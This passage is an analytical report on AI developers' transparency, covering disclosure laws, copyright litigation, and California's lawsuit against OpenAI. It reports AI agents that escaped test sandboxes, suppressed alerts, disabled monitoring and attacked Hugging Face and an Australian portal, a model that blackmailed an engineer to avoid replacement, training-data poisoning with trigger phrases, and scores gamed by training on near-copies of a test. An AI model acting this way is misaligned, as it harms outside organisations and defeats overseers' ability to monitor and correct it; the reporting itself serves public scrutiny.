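When Bernal refused an injunction, he decided only that xAI hadn't met the demanding standard for emergency relief, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* emphasises. He didn't decide whether AB 2013 is valid. An appeal court can also reverse such a refusal, as the Ninth Circuit did in *X Corp.* after the trial judge had refused an injunction.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change. But Popular AI notes that Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the outcome, and the court had published no decision by 28 November.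 A ruling for California would make it harder for xAI to win, but the full case would still have to be decided.

The 9 November climate decision could help either side. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but found that the state probably couldn't make them report supply-chain emissions or the financial risks they face from climate change. Reporting the number of data points in a company's own datasets resembles the emissions reporting that the court allowed. It is less clear that a company knows who owns other people's material in those datasets, so a court could treat some of the twelve items differently from others.

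Sokhansanj points out that if the court adopted xAI's narrow view of commercial speech, other developers could challenge SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act on the same grounds. But those laws would be easier to defend against the property claim, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and both laws address dangers in which the public has a more obvious interest.

### How has naming a dataset led to lawsuits?

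To get past the first stage of an American copyright case, an author has to state facts that make it plausible that the company copied her work. She can then ask for internal documents through discovery, the process in which a court makes each side hand over evidence. A published dataset name can get her to discovery with little investigation. The table sorts seven cases by what information the plaintiffs had when they sued.

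| Case | Main evidence of use at the start | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2023) | GPT-3 paper mentioned two large collections of internet books | Publication, plus the model's summaries of the books |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2023) | LLaMA paper named Books3, a collection of pirated books | Publication |
| *Nazemian v. Nvidia* (2024) | Model cards named the Pile, a dataset that included Books3 | Publication |
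| *Hendrix v. Apple* (2025) | Apple's documentation named RedPajama, which included Books3 | Publication |
| *New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* (2023) | Published lists of web sources, and near-copies of articles | Publication and the model's output |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2024) | Anthropic had acknowledged using the Pile | Public statements, then discovery |
| *Millette v. Nvidia* (2024) | Internal messages about collecting YouTube videos | A leak to the news site 404 Media |

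The *Nvidia* case, brought by Abdi Nazemian and two other novelists, is a clear example of how copyright owners can use a disclosure. Nvidia stated in each model's card on Hugging Face that it had trained the model on the Pile. The Pile's creators had documented its contents, so the novelists could connect the cards to their own books. If Nvidia had written "publicly available text" instead, the novelists would have needed other evidence.

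Meta's LLaMA paper listed Books3 among its training data, and it was already public that the dataset came from a pirate library. Meta's next paper, for Llama 2, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had already withheld all details of its training data in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Book authors had not yet sued OpenAI at that point, but programmers had sued it over the coding tool Copilot. Fear of litigation may well have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

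Potential copyright damages far exceed any plausible saving from a more open model card, which gives developers a reason not to disclose their training data. Under American law, an author who registered her copyright in time can claim at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. If 100,000 of the books in a dataset qualified, the minimum would be $75 million and the maximum $15 billion.

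Yet a developer that discloses its dataset can still win a copyright case. In June 2025 the judge in *Kadrey* ruled for Meta because he found, on the evidence the authors had presented, that training on their books was fair use, which needs no permission. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the 13 authors have asked to appeal, arguing that judges already disagree about the question.

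The most expensive outcome so far came from discovery. The authors who sued Anthropic began with its use of the Pile, then learned from internal evidence that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from other sources. The judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, in a settlement covering the downloads found through discovery. The judge had declined to let the authors sue as a group over Books3, the dataset connected to Anthropic's public admissions.

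The admission still helped the authors get to discovery, but how much Anthropic had to pay depended on how it had obtained its books. A developer with properly licensed data risks much less by naming it, though it may still have to pay lawyers to prove that the licences are good. A payment to authors also isn't simply a loss to society, since the developer may already have owed them the money.

Staying silent doesn't prevent lawsuits. *The New York Times* got OpenAI's models to reproduce long passages from its articles, and a source told 404 Media about Nvidia's undisclosed video collection. Disclosure mainly affects how soon copyright owners find evidence and how much they spend looking for it.

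The summaries now appearing under AB 2013 are less risky for developers than the old papers. An author who reads that a dataset contains copyrighted material still can't tell whether her own book is in it. The EU's list of domains could be more useful to plaintiffs, particularly publishers with large websites, so new claims seem most likely to come from that disclosure.

### Which details could help an attacker?

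Some safety-test results are useful to attackers. The exact wording of a prompt that got past a model's filters could let others do the same, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. Detailed questions and correct answers from a test about biological weapons could save someone some of the work of developing one. A description of which actions a company's monitoring misses could help an intruder, or conceivably a later model trained on the report, avoid detection.

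A developer can usually publish its conclusion without the details that would help rivals, copyright owners or attackers. For example, it can report that testers defeated a filter in 5 of 100 attempts, how skilled they were and how long they took, without publishing the five successful prompts. Also withholding the success rate and the testers' skill would protect the company's reputation more than public safety.

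Training data creates a different risk, called poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. Google has given this as a reason for withholding details of its data. Experiments support the concern. Researchers led by Nicholas Carlini calculated in 2023 that $60 would have bought enough expired web domains to alter 0.01% of a well-known image dataset. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute needed only about 250 planted documents to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

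The image dataset was vulnerable because it was a public list of web addresses from which developers downloaded the pictures later. A summary that says "public internet data" gives an attacker no such list. The EU's domain list is more useful to an attacker, but it usually describes data the developer has already collected, and anyone can guess without it that the next model will train on Wikipedia. Openness about data also helps defenders. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) note that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset because they could inspect it. Rashkovich is a lawyer for one of the groups supporting California, but a summary under AB 2013, the law he defends, wouldn't have let anyone inspect the pictures.

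No well-documented attack appears to have started from a system card or a training-data summary. This offers little reassurance about publishing weapons information, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and investigators might never learn what the attacker had read. It is a better reason to publish ordinary facts about data, because misusing them would do less harm.

Redaction under SB 53 and regulator-only reporting in California and the EU keep dangerous details out of public view. These arrangements protect secrets from both criminals and rivals, and they are easy to overuse because readers can't tell whether a redaction hides an embarrassing score or instructions for making a pathogen. An outside evaluator with access to the full report could state publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change its conclusions. Regulators can do the same if they have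 the staff to read what they receive, but they also become a target, since one break-in could expose several companies' secrets.

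## Can a company be held liable for what it publishes?

An AI developer's published statements can create legal trouble in three ways. They may be false or misleading, they may contain promises the company breaks, or they may truthfully admit a failure, which people suing over that failure can use as evidence. Silence usually prevents claims about false statements, but large developers can no longer avoid making promises, because the law requires them to publish a safety framework. Staying silent about an accident helps only if nobody else discovers it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, involves all three problems, and no court has ruled on any of them.

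### False and misleading statements

American consumer law bans statements that would probably mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law, and states have their own versions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Securities law protects people who buy shares, including shares in private companies. Its best-known rule, Rule 10b-5, bans false statements about important facts if the company knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true. Investors who sue must also show that the falsehood cost them money. The SEC doesn't have to show a loss, and for some charges it only has to prove carelessness. The law is strictest about the document a company files before it lists its shares. The company is liable to investors for any important false statement in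 that document, even an honest mistake.

Regulators have already used these laws against companies that exaggerated their AI.

| Company | What it claimed | What regulators found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' personal data to pick investments | It had no such system | $225,000 penalty (SEC, 2024) |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty (SEC, 2024) |
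| Presto, which sells ordering systems to restaurants | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders | SEC order without a fine (2025) |
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed purchases automatically | Contract workers completed them by hand | Civil and criminal fraud charges against the founder (2025) |
| IntelliVision, which sells face recognition | It had trained on millions of faces, and its software had no racial or gender bias | It had used images of about 100,000 people and lacked evidence on bias | FTC order without a fine |
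| Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text | The detector was 98% accurate | Accuracy on general text was 53% | FTC order without a fine |

Most of these falsehoods were simple, and the companies' own records contradicted them. Delphia told SEC examiners in 2021 that it wasn't using clients' data as advertised, but kept making similar claims until 2023. IntelliVision's claims most resemble a model card because they covered training data and bias. An AI laboratory could face a similar charge if it advertised a benchmark score without disclosing that it had trained its model on the questions.

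Investors can claim much larger sums than these penalties, because they sue over the fall in the share price. In June 2025, Apple's shareholders accused the company of misleading them about how soon it could add advanced AI to Siri, its voice assistant. A 2% fall in the share price of a company worth $2 trillion, the valuation Anthropic was seeking, would cost shareholders $40 billion. They would still have to prove that a false statement caused the fall.

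A company can usually say nothing without breaking the law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that leaving out an important fact doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements unless the omission makes something else the company said misleading. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert, which is a half-truth. A developer that publishes a favourable hacking test but leaves out a worse one may also have told a half-truth, whereas one that publishes nothing about hacking has not.

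The filing for a stock market listing is an exception, because the law specifies what it must contain. A company can be liable for leaving out a required fact even if everything in the document is true.

Opinions can also mislead. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a developer that has hardly tested a model could mislead investors by saying it believes the model is safe to release.

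A warning can also create liability if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook for warning that user data could be misused when it already had been. A developer should therefore check whether any of its agents have already escaped from a test before warning that they "may" do so.

### Why vague statements are safer

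Courts seldom punish general optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because they assume that sensible people don't rely on it. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, promoted the company's ethics code and then resigned in 2010 after breaking it. Investors sued, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for the company because an ethics code mostly expresses aspirations, which can't be true or false in the way a factual claim can. The court also worried that a different ruling would turn almost any misconduct into securities fraud.

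Massey Energy, a coal company, published accident rates to support its claims about safety. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of its mines in 2010, investors sued, alleging that the rates were false. A judge let the case proceed, and the company's new owner settled it for $265 million.

A lawyer could conclude from these cases that a developer should write "we take safety seriously" and leave out the numbers. Suppose a precise promise about monitoring would bring in an extra $5 million in profit from customers who value it, and the company has a 5% chance of breaking it. If breaking it would cost $50 million in court, the expected cost is $2.5 million, so the promise is worth publishing. If it would cost $150 million, the expected cost is $7.5 million, and the company does better with a vague sentence. Higher penalties make published promises more reliable, but companies publish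 fewer of them, and customers learn nothing from the vague sentences that replace them.

Legal risk is a better reason to be vague about future plans than about past tests. Before a company publishes a test result, it can check that it ran the test and that the figure is right, so a precise and complete account is fairly safe, even if the result is bad for business. A promise to repeat the test next year is riskier, because the company can't be certain that it will have enough staff or computing power.

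Lawsuits can also make a company stop publishing. A Californian activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over press releases and letters defending conditions in its overseas factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that these statements were commercial speech, so the state's laws on consumer deception applied to them. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million, although nobody had proved its statements false. It also stopped issuing its corporate responsibility report until 2005, when it published one that listed its suppliers' factories. Kasky relied partly on the Unfair Competition Law, which California is now using against OpenAI.

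### When a company breaks its own published rules

A safety policy on a website is not normally a contract with the public, so breaking it does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The Hewlett-Packard case shows that investors who sue may also lose. But regulators can treat a specific promise as a claim about what the company does. The FTC has enforced companies' privacy policies this way for more than two decades. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 to settle charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

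California's SB 53 makes such cases simpler, because a large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own frontier AI framework. The state doesn't have to prove that the framework deceived anyone.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of this kind of violation in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and was treating it as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It had released the model without extra safeguards to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving its overseers or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said the framework required these safeguards at this level.

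OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with an ability to work alone for long periods. It had no definitive test of that ability, but it concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

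Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, argued that SB 53 requires very little of a company, because the company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly. This is a good argument. If the plan didn't say what OpenAI meant, the company could have corrected it before releasing the model instead of explaining its interpretation in the system card.

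A court might hesitate to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule in its own frontier AI framework. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but no court has decided whether to read these frameworks the same way. If judges instead give developers the benefit of the doubt, developers will have a reason to write unclear frameworks.

OpenAI also has a separate compliance framework, and a court might decide that SB 53 binds the company to that document and not to the Preparedness Framework.

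California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't say publicly whether his office was investigating the February allegation. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of again breaking its framework, and therefore SB 53, with the releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. No court has decided whether any of the three releases broke the law.

Before 2026, OpenAI could have avoided this kind of dispute by not publishing a framework. It now has to publish one, but a framework with few commitments is still safer for the company than an ambitious one.

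### What California accuses OpenAI of

Bonta's lawsuit is about a different event. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's computer systems. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two older legal grounds on its first page. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, not that any customer actually was. The other ground is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people.

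California says that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with four assurances:

- that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- that it monitored its models robustly;
- that it tested them in environments secure enough to contain them;
- that it kept experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

The state alleges that OpenAI in fact removed safeguards for experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

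A claim of "constant oversight" is specific enough that it would be false if nobody was watching. "Appropriate safeguards" is closer to puffery, and OpenAI's lawyers will probably argue that it is. The exact wording and context of OpenAI's original statements could therefore matter a great deal.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the lawsuit mentions incidents the company had started disclosing voluntarily. The table lists the main statements and how the state uses them.

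| What OpenAI disclosed | How California uses it |
|---|---|
| Warnings, over nearly a decade, about cyberattacks by AI | OpenAI knew the danger |
| Its Preparedness Framework, which calls for continuous monitoring | OpenAI failed to do what its own policy required |
| An October 2026 report that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | OpenAI's assurances about control were misleading |
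| A research report a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise | The danger is growing |
| An admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | The July attack was not an isolated accident |

The details about the framework come from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. The October and November reports appear in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI gave the figure of 80 to the state, and NPR notes that it is higher than what the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the figure refers to cases OpenAI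 reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, described "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published a separate independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Pusateri also said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had found. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

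Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may have published a thorough report on the July attack and still have given investigators very little about the other incidents. The state criticises OpenAI for withholding information while using what the company did disclose as evidence.

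California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But a court can instead count each misleading communication as a violation, as a trial judge did in a case against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties in that case.

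These are all still allegations. OpenAI has not had a chance to test the state's evidence in court, and the judge could reject one or both claims.

### Other cases built on companies' own words

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. They make an exception when a company's opponent offers the company's own statements against it. A company's report can therefore be used as evidence against it, even if the report was honest and lawful to publish.

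Within weeks, state attorneys general had already used OpenAI's account of the July test this way. Their letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), quoted what appears to be the company's explanation that it ran the agent "without production classifiers", the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Such filters would interfere with a test of a model's full abilities, but the attorneys general presented their absence as a sign of recklessness. They demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Alabama then opened an investigation into whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

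In a separate case about ChatGPT's safety, the Florida Attorney General's Office is suing OpenAI for deceptive trade practices. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the state cites OpenAI's April 2025 admission that its GPT-4o model had become too flattering. OpenAI made that admission while withdrawing the update that caused the problem, as a responsible company should when it finds a fault.

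In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other campaign groups took the same approach when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes years of warnings by the companies' executives and researchers, including Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also cites Anthropic's amended S-1, dated 10 November, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

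The warning may help Anthropic if its investors sue, but the campaigners quoted it in their own lawsuit within days. The groups may also struggle because private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law, unlike the attorney general, must show that they themselves lost money or property.

### Would OpenAI have been safer if it had kept quiet?

OpenAI could not have kept the July attack secret, because Hugging Face already knew about it. Keeping quiet would have worked better for incidents that left no trace outside the company, such as agents disabling its internal monitoring. Even then, an employee could report the incident or the state could demand the records, and a judge or jury might punish a cover-up more harshly than the original mistake.

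Suppose disclosing an incident brings a 50% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $100 million, for an expected cost of $50 million. If the company hides the incident and outsiders find out, a lawsuit is certain and costs $200 million. Hiding it is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. An AI agent that breaks into someone else's computers leaves records there, so the chance of discovery is often above 25%, but it may well be lower for a failure that only a few engineers saw. The legal incentive to stay silent is therefore strongest for incidents that outsiders are least likely to learn about unless the company reports them.

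California's rules of evidence already stop plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an incident to prove that a company was at fault. OpenAI could probably invoke this rule for its stronger test environments. The rule is much less likely to cover a report on why the old environment failed, although that report would be more useful to other laboratories.

### Could the law protect honest disclosure?

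A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some kinds of liability if it meets certain conditions. SB 53 has a small one, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on false statements. This protects a developer that makes an honest mistake in a system card, but not one whose accurate report is used as evidence about an accident.

Congress went further in 1998, when many people feared that computers would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies were reluctant to share what they knew about faults in their products. A law passed that year barred plaintiffs in private lawsuits from using a company's disclosures about its readiness as evidence of the facts disclosed, with exceptions for bad faith. The law also made it harder to sue over inaccurate disclosures unless the company had known they were false, intended to deceive or been reckless.

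A similar law for AI incident reports would encourage companies to explain what went wrong. The main objection is that people harmed by a model could lose their best evidence. A company might also put its most damaging facts into a report just to keep them out of court. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting only the report, so plaintiffs could still prove the same facts from computer logs, emails and witnesses. The 1998 law didn't apply to enforcement by public authorities, so a copy of it wouldn't have stopped California from using OpenAI's reports.

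In aviation, plaintiffs in damages suits can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. This lets the board discuss causes freely without hiding the facts from victims. This arrangement would be harder to apply to AI today, because the developer usually writes the main report on its own accident. People would have less reason to trust a protected report from a company than one from an independent board.

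Some proposals offer legal protection in exchange for publishing. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield developers from some lawsuits over mistakes their AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, though it could redact trade secrets. The protection wouldn't cover fraud or recklessness.

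The bill would give developers a strong financial reason to publish model cards, but a model card doesn't make a model safer. If a developer disclosed a high error rate and a doctor used the model anyway, the doctor or the patient could bear a loss that the developer was better able to prevent. The bill also wouldn't have helped in the Hugging Face case, where no professional was using the model.

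Confidential reporting avoids most of the publicity, but the company has to trust whoever receives the report. OpenAI told the attorney general's office how often it had lost control of its agents, and the figure then appeared in a public lawsuit. The office was investigating the company and hadn't promised to keep the figure secret, but other companies will still have noticed what happened.

Pilots in the United States can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator can't use these reports to punish pilots, and it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The most useful idea for AI is probably to have separate bodies collect reports and punish violations. But removing names would do little to hide which company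 filed a report when only a handful train frontier models, and a promise never to punish a company based on its reports could protect one that keeps making the same dangerous mistake. A workable version for AI would need to cover near misses, exclude serious harm and reckless conduct, and let the state prosecute with evidence it finds elsewhere.

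## Does admitting failures damage a company's reputation?

A company that admits a failure usually loses some goodwill. Research on other industries suggests that it loses more when someone else reveals the failure first, but this comparison leaves out the failures that nobody reveals. AI developers have had several public failures, but nobody appears to have measured how much their candour, or lack of it, changed what customers did.

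### A blackmail test and its headlines

In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 that reported the results of a staged test. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, Claude still threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

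Anthropic explained that it had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. In the finished model, such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that its findings didn't amount to "a major new risk".

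Most of these conditions were missing from the headlines. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, includes one, the threat of removal. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) includes none. PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline, where readers could easily mistake it for the rate in ordinary use. But in the articles themselves, the BBC described the emails, the restricted choice and the model's preference for ethical options, and PC Gamer wrote that the figure needed context.

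The headlines also left out a finding that was arguably worse for Anthropic. Early versions of the model would readily plan terrorist attacks when prompted, and the company's fixes included restoring a training dataset it had accidentally omitted. Fortune (2025) mentioned the dangerous requests in its article but put the engineer's affair in the headline.

*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a backlash on social media, where some people pointed out that the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Much of the anger was about a different test, in which the model reported its users' apparent wrongdoing to the authorities. Anthropic itself warned that this behaviour could misfire if a model had incomplete information, and advised customers to be careful with instructions that invited it. A company about to give Claude access to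 its email had good reason to care, so some of the goodwill Anthropic lost reflected an informed judgement about its product.

### Why the most thorough tester can look the most dangerous

Suppose two laboratories have equally safe models, each of which fails 5% of stress tests. One runs 100 tests and the other runs ten. If both publish every failure, the first will report five on average and has less than a 1% chance of reporting none, while the second has a 60% chance of reporting none. A reader who counts failures will conclude that the more careful laboratory has the more dangerous model. Journalists make this worse by picking the most alarming result, because the most alarming of 100 results is usually worse than the most alarming of ten.

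In *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic reported so much strange behaviour because it did research that other companies didn't. One way to check this is to give different companies' models the same test. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* did this, running 16 models from several developers through a blackmail scenario 100 times each.

| Model | Developer | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|---|
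| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

The behaviour wasn't unique to Claude, but Claude Opus 4 tied for the highest rate, so the comparison only partly clears Anthropic. Llama's rate was zero, though a small addition to the prompt raised it to 12%. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its rivals' models did the same thing, but it released its code so that others could check.

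Goldman worried that the backlash would make other companies less open, but her examples don't show that it did, because they predate it. In the two months before the blackmail story, Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The backlash didn't deter Anthropic, whose card for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had 319 pages.

That card caused a different problem. According to Fortune (2026), researchers and users objected to a guardrail that worked without notifying users, which they had learned about from a passage deep in the 319-page document. Anthropic then promised to be more transparent about the guardrail. People were angry about something the company had chosen to do and about having to dig for it, so disclosing the guardrail in the card did little to protect Anthropic from the charge of hiding it.

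A well-known failure also gives a developer a strong reason to improve that particular score. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. It also reports that training on near-copies of the test could cut the blackmail rate without improving a model's behavior in other situations. Anthropic says it therefore switched to broader training. An outsider who sees only the perfect score can't tell whether the model behaves better in general or only on the test.

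### How five incidents of 2026 became public

The blackmail was fictional, but in 2026 AI agents got into real organisations' computers. The companies responsible differed in how quickly they disclosed this and whether they did so before anyone else.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI's admission on 21 July, company and outside reports in August, California's lawsuit in November |
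| Anthropic models enter outside systems during tests | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | A higher published estimate of catastrophic risk in September |
| Meta | By August | August | Meta, in a statement | Inclusion in campaigners' general lawsuit over AI risk in November |
| Google | By September | September | The press, after which Google confirmed it | Inclusion in the same lawsuit |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister, two weeks after OpenAI's private notice | A government review, and plans for a regulator and penalties |

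When Hugging Face announced that it had been breached, no one had publicly identified the attacker. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes days of speculation before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Anthropic's announcement came nine days later. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the announcement covered breaches at three organisations and misconfigured tests going back to April. This counts as voluntary disclosure, but OpenAI's admission had already made it likely that people would ask other laboratories about similar incidents.

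OpenAI has been in the most legal trouble, but five cases are too few to show that this is because it didn't disclose first. The attack on Hugging Face was also more serious than a typical testing accident, and OpenAI had more incidents to explain. If the order of disclosure decided the outcome, Google should have fared worse than Anthropic, but California sued neither company over its incident.

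OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack also suffered because it came out in pieces. On 25 July, four days after the company's admission, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, demanded complete records that independent researchers could examine. OpenAI promised a technical report (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*), which it published in late August. Later an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since at least 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity seemed to go beyond what the August report described, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The same article says OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after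 third parties had reported them. Once outsiders have found several omissions, a thorough report earns a company much less trust, because readers wonder what else is missing.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The Medicare incident is the best evidence that a company can lose more goodwill by how it discloses a failure than by the failure itself. The agent obtained some non-public statistics and file names but no patient records, and officials rated the impact as low. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the hack as minor. Yet in September he said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, and that how it did so was unacceptable (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). The company had reported the incident by emailing a mailbox meant for security tips from the public.

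Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The public learned of the intrusion 97 days after it happened, and the delay had three parts:

- about 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the intrusion, which it found in a review of billions of agent runs;
- 29 days before the company told the agency in charge of the portal, which OpenAI attributed to "validating and investigating the facts";
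- 14 days before the government told the public.

Only the middle part was a delay in telling the victim about a known problem. The first part was a failure to detect the problem, and no disclosure policy could have shortened it. The government was also slow. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days.

Victims don't always want publicity, either. While the agency was investigating, its security chief told a ministerial adviser that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A developer that announces an incident immediately could expose a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed, so the date it told the victim is a better measure of its candour than the date it told the public.

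Australia's response could make prompt reporting more attractive. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including a deadline for reporting breaches and other harm that AI causes. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. OpenAI isn't expected to face penalties for the June intrusion, because it apparently broke no current law. Its slow and badly addressed email may still lead to stricter rules for the whole industry.

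### Do people forgive companies that confess first?

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals their own bad news before an opponent can. In 1993 Kipling Williams and colleagues tested it in mock trials, where some participants heard damaging evidence about the defendant from his own lawyer and others heard it from the prosecution. Those who heard it from his lawyer found the defendant more credible and were less likely to convict him.

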